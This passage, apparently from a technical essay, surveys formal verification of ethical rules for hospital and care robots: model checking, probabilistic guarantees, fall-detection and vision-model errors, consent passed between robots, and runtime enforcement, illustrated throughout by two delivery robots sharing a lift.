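These statements concern single moments, so they can't rule out endless waiting. If the other road's light stayed green forever, this one could stay red forever without violating any of them. The paper derives the statements for one program among several and doesn't report running a prover on them.

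### Three drones and their commanders

Of the older studies, *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) is the closest to the lift case. It describes two teams that search a disaster area with three drones between them. The model has 11 parts: the drones, five human commanders, two planning programs and the surroundings. The model checker, MCMAS, is designed for systems with several decision-makers, and its formulas can express what each one knows.

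The drones compete for resources. If two planned routes overlap before take-off, the model must warn a commander in the next step, which leaves a person to resolve the conflict. A planning program may give a drone a new route only if the commander responsible isn't flying that drone by hand. This requirement treats a commander's attention as a resource, much as a hospital might treat a nurse's.

The ethical part is simpler. An engineer gives each consequence a number. A utilitarian drone may take only the actions with the highest number, and a "do no harm" drone may take any action whose number isn't negative. At the lift, "do no harm" would rule out both orders, because each makes a patient wait too long.

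The formulas for these choices check only that a given set of consequences leads the model to the matching list of permitted actions. They don't test whether the engineer's numbers are right, just as the intensive care proof didn't test its outcome labels.

The study also uses fairness conditions, which exclude any path on which either of two drones permanently stops heading for tasks. A similar condition for the lift, such as "robot A enters the lift again and again", would be a mistake because it would remove the endless-waiting counterexample while leaving the arbiter unchanged.

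MCMAS checked a far larger model than the other tools did, and it was also the fastest.

| Model | States | Time | Robots making ethical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-O-bot | 652,573 to 746,497 | 20 to 31 seconds per property | One |
| Asimov robot, two tasks | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds per property | One |
| Asimov robot, three tasks | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours per property | One |
| Drone teams | About 7 × 10³⁸ | 9.5 seconds for 31 formulas | Three |

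SPIN checked the Care-O-bot model at roughly 30,000 states a second. The Asimov robot's checker worked from an automatically converted version of the robot's control program and checked fewer than 30 states a second. MCMAS stores large sets of states as compact diagrams and works on a whole set at once rather than visiting states one by one, which is very effective when the model has a regular structure.

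This comparison is rough because the researchers used different computers and a "state" holds much more in some models than in others. It does suggest that a tool like MCMAS could check ten delivery robots if an engineer describes them simply. The slower method has the advantage of checking the robot's own program, whereas a hand-written model may differ from the software on the ward.

More recent methods start from the norms. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, automatically build a model of an autonomous system from its obligatory, permitted and forbidden actions, then query the model in temporal logic. Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, analyse SLEEC rules with abstract state machines, which describe a system as a set of updates to its current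 state.

### A fall while the robot is fetching pasta

A robot can break its rules even when the rules don't contradict each other. The last stage of the procedure by Calinescu and colleagues therefore compares a robot's design with its SLEEC rules. Engineers draw the design as a diagram in a language called RoboChart. Software translates both the diagram and the rules into tock-CSP, the notation also used for the pairwise rule checks, and a model checker checks whether the design can do anything the rules don't allow.

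The comparison has to treat perception separately from action. To follow a rule that applies above a certain temperature, a robot needs a temperature reading, but it doesn't need its own thermometer if it can get the reading from the house. Standard comparison methods can't make this distinction, so the researchers use a new one.

Their example is a flawed design for ALMI, the home robot that helps with cooking. The engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The fall rule requires a call for help within 4 minutes if the person assents. The model checker finds this sequence:

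| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is mealtime, the person isn't busy, and the robot tells them |
| 1 | The robot starts fetching ingredients, and the person falls |
| 4 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 6 | The person assents, and the robot calls for help |

The call comes 5 minutes after the fall, a minute too late. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the team must change how the robot abandons a task. The sequence also contains a second delay, the 2 minutes between the robot dropping the ingredients and the call. Removing either delay would bring the call within the deadline.

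Comparing the rules with each other could not have revealed this fault, because the rules did not cause it. Testing could easily have missed it too, since the robot responds late to a fall only if it is busy with another task. Once a design passes, other tools can generate the robot's code from the diagram, which reduces the risk that the program differs from the model.

The example and its rules involve only one robot. A hospital could check its two delivery robots in the same way, one at a time. Robot B's design would meet its 8-minute rule if the lift is available within 2 minutes of a request, and robot A's would meet its 10-minute rule if the lift is available within 4 minutes. Checking the robots separately limits state explosion, since ten robots would need ten small models instead of one very large one.

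Someone then has to check the arbiter against all of those assumptions together. That check fails in the lift case, because one robot has to wait 6 minutes if both request the lift at minute 0.

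## Calculating the chance that a rule is broken

The example so far assumes that every lift trip takes exactly 6 minutes. Real trips vary because the lift stops for visitors and some doors take longer to close. Suppose a trip takes 4 minutes with probability 0.7 and 6 minutes with probability 0.3. An ordinary model checker rejects both orders, because two slow trips in a row are possible and would make the second delivery late. It gives the same answer for a failure that happens once a year as for one that happens every other day, so it can't help the hospital choose between the orders.

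Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a violation is. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to verify programs that make random choices. The engineer gives each step in the model a probability, and the requirement can include a threshold. For the lift, the requirement might be P≥0.9(◇OnTime), meaning "with probability at least 0.9, both deliveries arrive by their deadlines".

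### The lift with uncertain trips

The blood is still due by minute 8 and the pain relief by minute 10. Two trips can combine in four ways.

| First trip | Second trip | Probability if independent | Probability if always equal | Blood first | Pain relief first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.49 | 0.70 | Both on time | Both on time |
| 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.21 | 0 | Both on time | Blood 2 minutes late |
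| 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.21 | 0 | Both on time | Blood 2 minutes late |
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.09 | 0.30 | Pain relief 2 minutes late | Blood 4 minutes late |

If the trips are independent, sending the blood first has a 0.91 probability of meeting both deadlines, and sending the pain relief first has a 0.49 probability. Only sending the blood first passes the 0.9 threshold.

But a crowd of visitors could slow both trips. If a slow first trip always means a slow second one, both orders have the same probability of success, 0.70, and neither passes.

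In most lifts, whether the second trip is slow probably depends partly on whether the first was. Let q be the chance that the second trip is slow when the first one was, and keep each trip's overall chance of being slow at 0.3. Sending the blood first then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3q, and sending the pain relief first succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.3q. These probabilities are equal only when q is 1, so the blood should go first whenever q is less than 1. If q is 1, a hospital could still prefer to send the blood first because the late delivery would be 2 minutes late instead of 4.

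The engineer therefore needs to check the lift's records for runs of slow trips, and the model must be able to represent them. In a Markov chain, the simplest kind of probabilistic model, the chances of each next step depend only on the current state. If the state doesn't record how long the first trip took, the model treats the trips as independent. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) describes a care robot that helps people dress and needs four interdependent models, one of which gives the probability that the robot picks up a garment within 90 seconds.

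An engineer who hasn't yet chosen a rule for the arbiter can use a Markov decision process, which includes choices as well as random events. The checker finds the highest and lowest probabilities of success over all possible choices, and can produce the rule that achieves the highest. For the lift with independent trips, the highest probability is 0.91 and the lowest is 0.49 if the arbiter must always send a robot when the lift is free. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a project in which robots working in offices and care homes repeated such calculations as their maps of the building changed.

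### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

Exact calculation suffers from state explosion, just as ordinary model checking does. Statistical model checking avoids this by running the model many times at random and counting the successes. The result is an estimate with a margin of error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give a standard formula for the number of runs, k, that is always enough:

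*k ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²*

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside it. With 95 per cent confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 runs and a margin of 1 point requires 18,445. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model, which is the method's main advantage, although each run takes longer in a larger model.

Budde and colleagues found that many tools use less reliable formulas and give wrong results more often than their stated error rates. This can be a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose a robot breaks a rule in 1 per cent of runs and an engineer simulates 50 runs. The chance that none of them shows a violation is about 61 per cent. In that case, the usual textbook formula gives a risk of zero with no margin of error, while the Clopper–Pearson method, which Budde and colleagues recommend, gives a range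 from 0 to about 7 per cent.

Engineers can also apply the method to robot software in some detail. *AS2FM* (2025) demonstrates it on full models of robot control systems.

### Patients who tire and change their minds

People are harder to model than lifts. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, modelled a robot that guides a patient along a hospital corridor to a doctor's office. The patient's fatigue runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted). While the patient walks, it follows

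*F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)*

where F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the walk and λ is higher for people who tire quickly. It falls along a similar curve while the patient rests.

The researchers represent people's free choices as random events. At regular intervals the model draws a random number, and if it is high enough, the patient starts or stops walking without being told to. When the robot's control program tells the patient to start or stop, the patient obeys only with a certain probability. Patients can't choose to walk somewhere else. The same model can describe staff, who may follow the robot, lead it or wait for it to bring something.

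| Task | Time limit | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Guide a young, healthy patient | 5 minutes | 72–82% |
| Guide an older, healthy patient | 5 minutes | 80–90% |
| Guide a patient with severe lung disease | About 17 minutes | Under 10% |
| Serve two people, starting with a full battery | About 8 minutes | At least 90% |
| Serve two people, starting with 11% charge | About 33 minutes | 40–50% |

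The older patient walks less than half as fast as the young one but does at least as well. Lestingi and colleagues don't explain this, though the two ranges overlap slightly.

The patient with lung disease has a low chance of success because of a rule that protects patients from exhaustion. The control program makes patients rest when their fatigue passes 0.9 and lets them continue when it falls to 0.3. In one simulation, this patient rested for about 1,000 seconds and still had not arrived after a second stretch of walking. A designer could raise the chance of success by letting the patient become more exhausted, so a hospital should set a limit on fatigue as a separate requirement.

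The group then tested its predictions in stages. In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) turned the model into code that controls a robot and tested the code in simulation. In *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023) used a real robot in a university building, with simulated people. The 337 runs took about 64 hours.

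The gap between predicted and observed success was largest for a robot leading a person within 40 seconds. The model predicted success in 43 per cent of runs, and the robot succeeded in about 50 per cent of 110 runs. The margins of error overlap, so this is a reasonable match. When the battery was almost empty, the model predicted certain failure, and all 107 runs failed.

These tests provide good evidence for the model of the robot and its battery, but little evidence about real patients. The simulated people moved according to code generated from the same model that made the predictions, so their behaviour was bound to fit it fairly well. Lestingi and colleagues say they still need to test the human part with real people. A separate study, *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios* (Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, 2023), added human errors whose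 likelihood a designer can adjust.

The 2023 study with the real robot includes a small resource conflict, in which two patients and two doctors need the same robot. At first the robot took the healthier patient to a waiting room before the frailer one. When the researchers reversed the order, the frailer patient had longer to rest before walking on to the doctor. That patient's estimated peak fatigue fell from 0.60 to 0.38, while the other's hardly changed (0.29 to 0.30). The chance of finishing within 1,300 seconds rose from 42 to 56 per cent. This is closer to the lift case with the 12-minute deadline than to the original dilemma, because a better order helped one patient with almost no harm to the other. The model has only one active robot at a time, so it would have to be changed to cover two robots at a lift.

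### Learning a policy under a constraint

A robot can also learn a policy, which assigns an action to every state, by trying to maximize its reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps the reward separate from the norms. Its example is an imagined home robot that gets more reward for finishing its tasks quickly. To save time, the robot might put breakfast before the shower, or hurry someone who wants to linger over coffee. Stating the norms directly is easier than finding a reward that reflects them all.

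Norms can be written in a probabilistic version of STIT logic, for example "the robot ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.9, the pain relief arrives on time". The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm, then goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it discards any action that would leave the chance of success below the threshold, then switches to the best remaining action if that earns more reward. It stops when no switch would earn more.

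A policy can pass the threshold test in every state and still break the limit overall. Suppose a robot has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the lift in time. There, a careful action succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a faster, better-rewarded one 92 per cent. With the careful action, the overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent. The algorithm would allow the faster action because 92 per cent is above the 90 per cent threshold, but the overall chance would then be 0.95 × 0.92, or about 87 per cent. Makarova and Abbas's proof wrongly assumes that passing the test in each state keeps the whole policy within the limit. An engineer should therefore check the finished policy with a probabilistic model checker.

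The algorithm can also stop at a poor policy. In a six-state model of a robot on a grid, it ended with a policy worth 26 points when the best permitted one was worth 79. Makarova and Abbas added occasional random choices to help it move past poor policies. Under a stricter norm on the same grid, the modified algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

Their method also treats all other agents as part of an environment that behaves according to fixed probabilities. If robot A learned this way at the lift, it would treat robot B's arrivals as chance events. If B were learning too, its behaviour would change and A's probabilities would soon be out of date.

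### Degrees of truth

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. If "the patient is severely ill" is true to degree 0.8, this means that the patient fits the description fairly well, not that the patient has an 80 per cent chance of being severely ill.

Dyoub and Lisi again use the example of a patient who refuses medicine. The program rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, then works out from these whether the risk of harm is low, medium or high. At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again at once. This takes 12 simple rules. Dyoub and Lisi turned the rules into a Petri net, a diagram of which conclusions lead to which others, and searched it for missing rules,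 contradictions, loops and redundant rules, but found none.

They then compared the rules with a version agreed with medical experts, which showed that the program had left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After they added these consequences, the program passed one of two test cases. In the other, the recommendation to try again later had to score above 0.70 but scored 0.64. By the paper's formula, the score should be about 0.51, because the last rule's certainty of 0.8 also counts.

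The first check shows that the rules are consistent with each other, and the second shows that they match what the experts wrote. Neither measures the chance that a patient comes to harm. Both sets of rules also rate the risk as low for a mildly ill patient in a bad mental condition, so comparing them can't show whether that rating is a mistake.

### Who may accept a 9 per cent risk

With independent trips and the blood going first, the pain relief is late 9 per cent of the time. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that technical standards for safety-critical systems already set acceptable failure rates, known as safety integrity levels. Makarova and Abbas admit that a threshold can seem arbitrary ("why not 0.51? why not 0.99?") but say that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of components and a wider safety argument. Failure rates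 help to show how reliable a lift can be, but they can't settle how often a hospital may leave someone in pain.

The percentage also doesn't show how often the conflict happens or who bears the risk. If the two robots meet at the lift once a day, 9 per cent means about 33 late deliveries of pain relief a year. Patients in pain bear all of the risk, because blood that goes first is never late in this model. An engineer can calculate the figure but has no authority to accept it for those patients. They could agree to wait, but the hospital has to set the threshold before it knows who they will be. The decision should probably belong to senior clinicians responsible for both wards, who should see the yearly number as well as the percentage.

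A probability below 1 isn't enough to satisfy an absolute duty to deliver pain relief by minute 10. The robot breaks that duty if it arrives at minute 12, however unlikely the delay was. A threshold creates a different duty, which is to make delivery on time likely enough. The arbiter can fulfil that duty even when the medicine is late. This seems reasonable, since the delivery time depends partly on whether the lift is full of visitors.

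The hospital can still make a duty absolute if the robots can always meet it. The rule "When both robots are waiting, send the blood first" concerns only what the arbiter does, and an ordinary model checker can verify it. Under this rule, the blood in this example arrives by minute 6, so its deadline can be absolute too. Statistical model checking could not prove that either duty is always met, because it only samples the possible runs.

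The 9 per cent figure is also correct only at minute 0. After a slow first trip, the chance that the pain relief will be late rises to 30 per cent if the trips are independent, and to 100 per cent if a slow trip is always followed by another. The hospital could add a rule that the arbiter alerts a nurse whenever this chance passes 20 per cent. The alert would reach the nurse at minute 6, four minutes before the deadline. If the trips are independent, though, seven in ten of these alerts would be unnecessary.

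## Why a proof may fail to hold on a ward

Suppose an engineer proves that the blood always arrives by minute 8 if the arbiter sends it first, and one evening it arrives at minute 12. The proof can still be correct, because it shows that a model meets a specification, while the patient depends on a real lift and program. Three kinds of failure can make what happens on the ward differ from the proven result.

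| Failure | Example at the lift | Can formal verification detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The rule puts all blood first, even routine stock that no patient is waiting for | Only if the rule clashes with another rule or with a purpose that someone has written down |
| Wrong model | A trip takes 6 minutes in the model but 12 during visiting hours | Not by itself, because a proof takes its model as given |
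| Wrong software | The program reads a missing deadline as minute 0 and sends the linen first | Yes, if engineers check the program itself or generate it from the verified model |

### What counts as harm

The widely accepted principle "do no harm" makes a poor specification. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing robots that do no harm* that healthcare robots need the principle, because a nurse who hands a task to a robot still has the same duties to the patient. They also explain why a program can't follow it as it stands.

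A surgical robot has to cut the patient. The incision is acceptable but accidentally nicking an artery is not, so the rule has to distinguish between injuries according to the task. Leaving a sponge inside the patient is an omission, but Hutler and colleagues count it as causing harm because the robot took on the task and didn't finish it.

By that reasoning, "do no harm" forbids letting either robot use the lift first, since each has taken on a delivery. If a late delivery counted only as allowing harm, the principle would permit either order. A designer has to decide whether a late delivery does harm or only allows it before anyone can prove that the arbiter follows the principle.

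The principle doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either, and an engineer needs a number, such as at most one collision in 100,000 trips. Every trip along a corridor carries a small chance of knocking someone over, so a robot that accepted no risk would never move. Hutler and colleagues read the principle roughly as "choose the treatment least likely to cause harm", which would count against a risky operation to save a limb, even though some patients would want it.

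This kind of fault comes to light when someone complains about a robot that followed all its rules. The best response so far is to write down the possible harms. One of the paper's co-authors is building a "harm ontology", a structured catalogue that links features of objects to the vulnerabilities of particular people. For instance, a wet floor might be a serious hazard to a patient with a walking frame but a minor one to a porter.

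A program can check a plan against such a catalogue, but people choose the entries. Hutler and colleagues regard the trade-offs between harms as political questions that society should settle through democratic institutions. They would also keep some judgements away from robots. For example, they doubt that a robot should apply the Andersons' principle and challenge a patient whose decision doesn't seem fully autonomous.

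### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances". Calinescu and colleagues quote him to explain why it is hard to tell whether a set of SLEEC rules is complete. The case of the unresponsive patient on the floor was one such gap.

A resuscitation team could be running to the lift with a trolley just as robot B gets permission to enter. Because the rules mention only the two robots, B would drive in and block the team, and the log would contain no violation. The model checker covered every sequence of events in its model, but the model didn't include a resuscitation team.

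Calinescu and colleagues say that developers still need formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. In the meantime, a hospital can write a rule for the unexpected, such as "if anyone else is at the lift door, stay out and tell the arbiter". It can also count the exceptions it has to add each month. A drop from ten in the first month to one in the sixth would be encouraging, although the late one could be the most serious.

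### Patients, families and hospitals that disagree

Suppose an older man asks his robot never to call anyone when he falls. His daughter wants a call every time, and his nurse wants one only if he has hit his head. All three requests are reasonable, but no rule satisfies them all. Even if the robot followed the chosen rule perfectly, the other two people could still complain. Calinescu and colleagues accept that such differences may rule out any agreement, and list disagreement among the reasons for cancelling a robot.

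Hospitals also have different priorities. One may rank blood above pain relief, while another with many dying patients does the reverse. If the robots move from one to the other, the old proof remains valid, but only for the first hospital's ranking.

An engineer can make the ranking of deliveries a setting, then use a model checker to confirm in advance that the arbiter always follows whichever ranking the hospital picks. Three kinds of delivery have 6 possible rankings and five kinds have 120, which is few enough to check every one.

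Individual patients' preferences are harder to account for because the robot may learn them only after it starts work. Calinescu and colleagues describe adapting to these preferences without losing the original guarantees as an unsolved problem. Neither method resolves disagreement about the ranking, so someone with authority over the ward has to choose one and defend it.

### Correct rules and false inputs

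Robots infer pain, assent and responsiveness from sensor data. A rule such as "when a person falls, call for help within 4 minutes" therefore applies when the robot registers a fall, and the robot may miss a fall or register one that did not happen.

Fall detectors have done better in laboratory tests than in studies with people who had dementia. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review, describes two systems that achieved 100 per cent accuracy when healthy people pretended to fall. One of these tests had only 35 falls, and by the Clopper–Pearson method, a system that detects all 35 could still miss up to about 10 per cent of falls.

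*Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a notable drop in performance when fall detectors trained on recorded data are used on live data from phones and watches. Soft falls are a particular problem, and a frail patient who slides slowly from a chair might produce that kind of signal.

Human records aren't a reliable standard for comparison. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* reports that, among patients with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, the facility's usual reporting caught only 28.4 per cent of the falls that video confirmed. A hospital that judged a robot against its incident log could therefore count many correct detections as false alarms.

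More capable AI models make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent.

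Misreading an image caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting. Extra reasoning helped little with this. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual ones.

These figures overstate how often a model would misread an ordinary scene, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the questions correctly in their original versions, which is below the best models' overall scores. But people tended to do best on images, where the models did worst, and a robot on a ward depends heavily on images.

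Asking a model again only partly helps, because roughly half of the lost consistency across the models came from questions that a model got wrong every time. Adding a second model from another supplier may not help much either, since different models often failed on the same variant. In one group of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. If two models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.25 per cent of the time. But an engineer shouldn't assume that the errors are independent, just as they shouldn't assume it of slow lift trips.

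### Robots that misjudge what they have done

A robot also has to recognise whether its action worked. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 AI models could tell, from recordings or still images, which of 2,197 attempts by robots to handle objects had succeeded. The best model scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

The models did well when they could judge success by which object had moved. They did little better than chance when success depended on contact, and none scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to classify the attempt as successful. On a ward, such a model could record that a patient had taken hold of a cup of tablets when the cup had dropped onto the bed.

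Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in this test, is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher. Cropping the images to the relevant part raised its score by 2.4 percentage points without retraining, so a camera pointed straight at the cabinet door might be an inexpensive improvement.

*ReViP* (2026) describes a more troubling error in a robot that moves cups. The researchers made the robot's internal signals indicate that it had grasped a cup when the cup wasn't in its gripper. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot still carried on to the destination. If robot B did the same with an empty cabinet, its log could show "blood delivered" at minute 6, and the log would pass a check against the 8-minute rule.

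Vision-language models can miss collisions and raise false alarms. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes a case in which a wall filled the view of the camera on a robot's arm, yet the model did not conclude that the robot had hit it. Models also raised false alarms about people standing still nearby. At a crowded lift, a missed collision could injure someone, while repeated false alarms would delay the blood.

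The best way to handle detection errors is to include them in both the model and the guarantee. If a detector catches 90 per cent of falls and the robot always calls for help when a fall is detected, the engineer can guarantee a call for at least 90 per cent of falls, but not for every fall. The detection rate should be measured on patients like those on the ward.

Designers can also choose which error to risk. Farrell and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car, mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is much less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. Similarly, mistaking a sleeping patient for an unconscious one wastes a nurse's time, while the opposite mistake could be fatal. A different kind of sensor, such as a scale under the blood bag, can catch some errors that cameras have in common.

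### Consent that lasts longer than a control cycle

A patient's consent to a robot's help may last for hours or days. Calinescu and colleagues describe it as an ongoing process that needs renewal only over days or weeks. A robot's control program makes decisions in fractions of a second, so it has to rely on the patient's stored answer.

A patient might agree on Monday that a robot may enter the room at night, then tell a nurse on Tuesday evening not to send it. The robot's program may read the stored "yes" ten times a second, but rereading it provides no new evidence of what the patient wants. When the robot enters on Tuesday night, its log shows valid consent at every step, even though the patient has withdrawn it.

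The difference in timescales also makes verification harder. A week contains about six million tenth-of-a-second steps, so counting each one in a model would soon cause state explosion.

An engineer can avoid much of the difficulty of modelling consent by treating it as a record with an expiry time and a list of events that cancel it, such as a refusal, sedation or a move to another ward. The property to verify is then "no action that needs consent starts after the consent has expired or been cancelled". The model only has to follow those events, not every control cycle. People still have to decide how often the robot should ask again, and anything a patient tells a nurse about consent has to reach the record.

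### Consent passed between robots

Consent becomes even less reliable when robots pass tasks to one another. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) represents a patient's consent as a list of six parts, ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | The person who consents | The patient in bed 4 |
| A | The actions allowed | Bringing meals and moving pillows |
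| S | Where they may happen | The patient's room |
| T | The period covered | 8 am to 4 pm |
| E | Actions the patient has ruled out | Helping with washing |
| P | Whether the robot may pass the consent on (1) or not (0) | 0, the default |

The original consent is C₀, and Cᵢ is what remains after step i in the chain:

*Cᵢ = fᵢ(Cᵢ₋₁, δᵢ, εᵢ)*

Here δᵢ is the difference between what one robot meant and what the next understood, and εᵢ is the change in the situation since the patient consented. The function fᵢ describes how a particular robot passes on the consent. Haklidir offers the equation to organise the problem, not to be calculated.

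Haklidir gives four reasons why the problem is worse for robots than for ordinary software. Many physical actions are irreversible, and consent goes out of date while a task waits. Later robots don't know the conditions under which the patient agreed, and each robot may interpret vague words a little more broadly than the one before.

In the main example, a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The robot nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver a medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to give it to the patient. Before acting, the system calculates a risk score, Γ, from four values between 0 and 1:

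*Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × age of consent + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × vagueness*

| | Giving the medicine | Moving a pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Age of consent (3 hours out of a maximum of 8) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Length of chain (3 or 2 steps out of a maximum of 5) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Vagueness | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Γ | 0.495 | 0.215 |
| Result with a threshold of 0.45 | Ask the patient again | Go ahead |

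The score alone would be a poor safeguard, because recent consent to one thing could offset a lack of consent to another. If the patient had agreed one hour earlier instead of three, Γ for the medicine would be 0.445, just under the threshold, although "daily care" would be no more likely to include medicine.

Haklidir's design has two further checks that don't depend on the score. One compares each action with the list of allowed actions and detects that giving medicine isn't on it. The other requires fresh consent for any action with an irreversibility of at least 0.7. An engineer could verify both as absolute rules, along with "if P is 0, no robot passes the consent on".

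Haklidir acknowledges that the weights and the threshold still need testing, and that people who get too many requests may start to agree without thinking. The system also can't yet handle a patient who withdraws consent partway through. The bedside robot would have to receive the withdrawal before giving the medicine, even if the patient had told only the robot nurse. None of the four EU laws that Haklidir reviews, including the AI Act, specifically addresses consent that passes through several robots.

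The same thing could happen at the lift. Suppose the patient in pain tells a ward robot at 9 am that the next dose can wait a few minutes if somebody else needs something urgently. The ward robot reports to robot A that the patient accepts a delay, and robot A reports to the arbiter that the patient accepts delays. By the afternoon, the arbiter is sending this patient's medicine last every time. A proof that the arbiter delays only patients who have agreed would still be valid.

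The robots should pass on the whole record of the patient's consent, including the number of delays and the time limit, not only a "yes". The engineer can then check that no robot's version allows more than the one it received (Cᵢ ⊆ Cᵢ₋₁). This prevents the recorded consent from becoming broader as it is passed on, but it can't correct the record if the first robot misunderstood the patient.

### The model and the running program

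Even if the rules are right and the sensors are accurate, the program on the ward can differ from the model that the engineer verified. Calinescu and colleagues call this a problem of traceability, because someone has to connect each idea in the rules to particular actions of the software.

Suppose a robot must call for help within 4 minutes of a fall. In the model, the call happens instantly, but in the program it might be a command that puts a message in a queue. If the hospital's network is down, the program could record the call at minute 1 even though the nurse's phone doesn't ring until minute 9. The robot has met its deadline only if "call" means putting the message in the queue, which isn't what the people who wrote the rule meant.

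Physical equipment can also behave unexpectedly. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on robots that would grasp debris in space, in which some requirements appeared to hold in simulation but ran into the limits of the real hardware. Even a correct result may no longer hold after a supplier updates the navigation software or a ward moves to another floor.

Generating the program from the verified model, or checking the program directly, removes some of these differences. Neither method covers a trained vision model inside the robot, so engineers have to test that model separately. A hospital should record which version of the software each proof covers and repeat the checks after every update.

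Farrell and colleagues describe a modular approach in which each component has its own assumptions and guarantees. If the hospital replaces a lift, engineers can recheck only the components whose assumptions involve it and keep the other results. Software that checks the robots during operation can catch some of the remaining differences between the assumptions and the ward.

### Why verify anyway

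Some proofs survive most of these difficulties, and verification is often more dependable when it finds a problem than when it finds none. The proof that one delivery in the lift case must be late assumes that each trip takes at least 6 minutes, so slower trips only strengthen it. Better sensors or cleverer arbiter software wouldn't prevent the late delivery. The guarantee that the blood arrives by minute 8 is much more fragile, since one crowded lift can delay the delivery past that time.

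Conflicts are also easiest to fix while the rules are still a document. Shortening a ban on calls from 4 minutes to 1 takes a few seconds at that stage, but if the conflict is discovered during a fire, someone could die. Careful people do miss such conflicts. In the LEGOS-SLEEC test, the checker found dozens of problems in rules that experts had already reviewed by hand.

A proof that a robot will behave well is also useful because the engineer has to state its assumptions. For the blood delivery, these include a trip of at most 6 minutes, a correct label on the cabinet and a program that matches the model. Staff can time the lift and check the labels. If the blood is late despite a valid proof, at least one assumption must be false, so investigators have a short list to start from.

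The main argument against verification is that it can make people overconfident. A manager who hears that the robots are "mathematically proven safe" may cut back on testing or supervision. Verification also takes up clinicians' and engineers' time. Farrell and colleagues suggest asking which questions formal methods suit best, instead of assuming they are always the answer. For delivery robots, the arbiter is a good candidate because its rules are few and explicit. Fall detection is a poor candidate, and a hospital would learn more by testing the detector with its own patients.

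## Enforcing the rules in use and judging the evidence

Runtime enforcement uses software to check a robot's actions during operation and block or change those that break a rule. This software has its own rules and assumptions, so a hospital needs evidence about it too.

### How an enforcer steps in

An enforcer monitors the events and measures named in the rules, such as a request for food or a low glucose reading. A rule fires when its trigger occurs and its conditions are true. The enforcer can then block an action, replace it or add another.

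*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, published in April 2026, has examples of all three. If an unauthorised person asks for a patient's medical data, the robot must refuse and explain why. If a patient stops exercising too early, the robot must encourage them instead of showing the next exercise. If a patient with low glucose asks for food between meals, it must provide an approved snack and inform a nurse.

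The system in that study, SLEEC@run.time, runs alongside the robot's own software in a loop:

1. The monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules use, such as "the room is too warm".
2. The enforcer runs a model of the rules and works out what the robot must do.
3. The executor turns each required action into tasks, such as speaking a sentence or showing a question on a screen.
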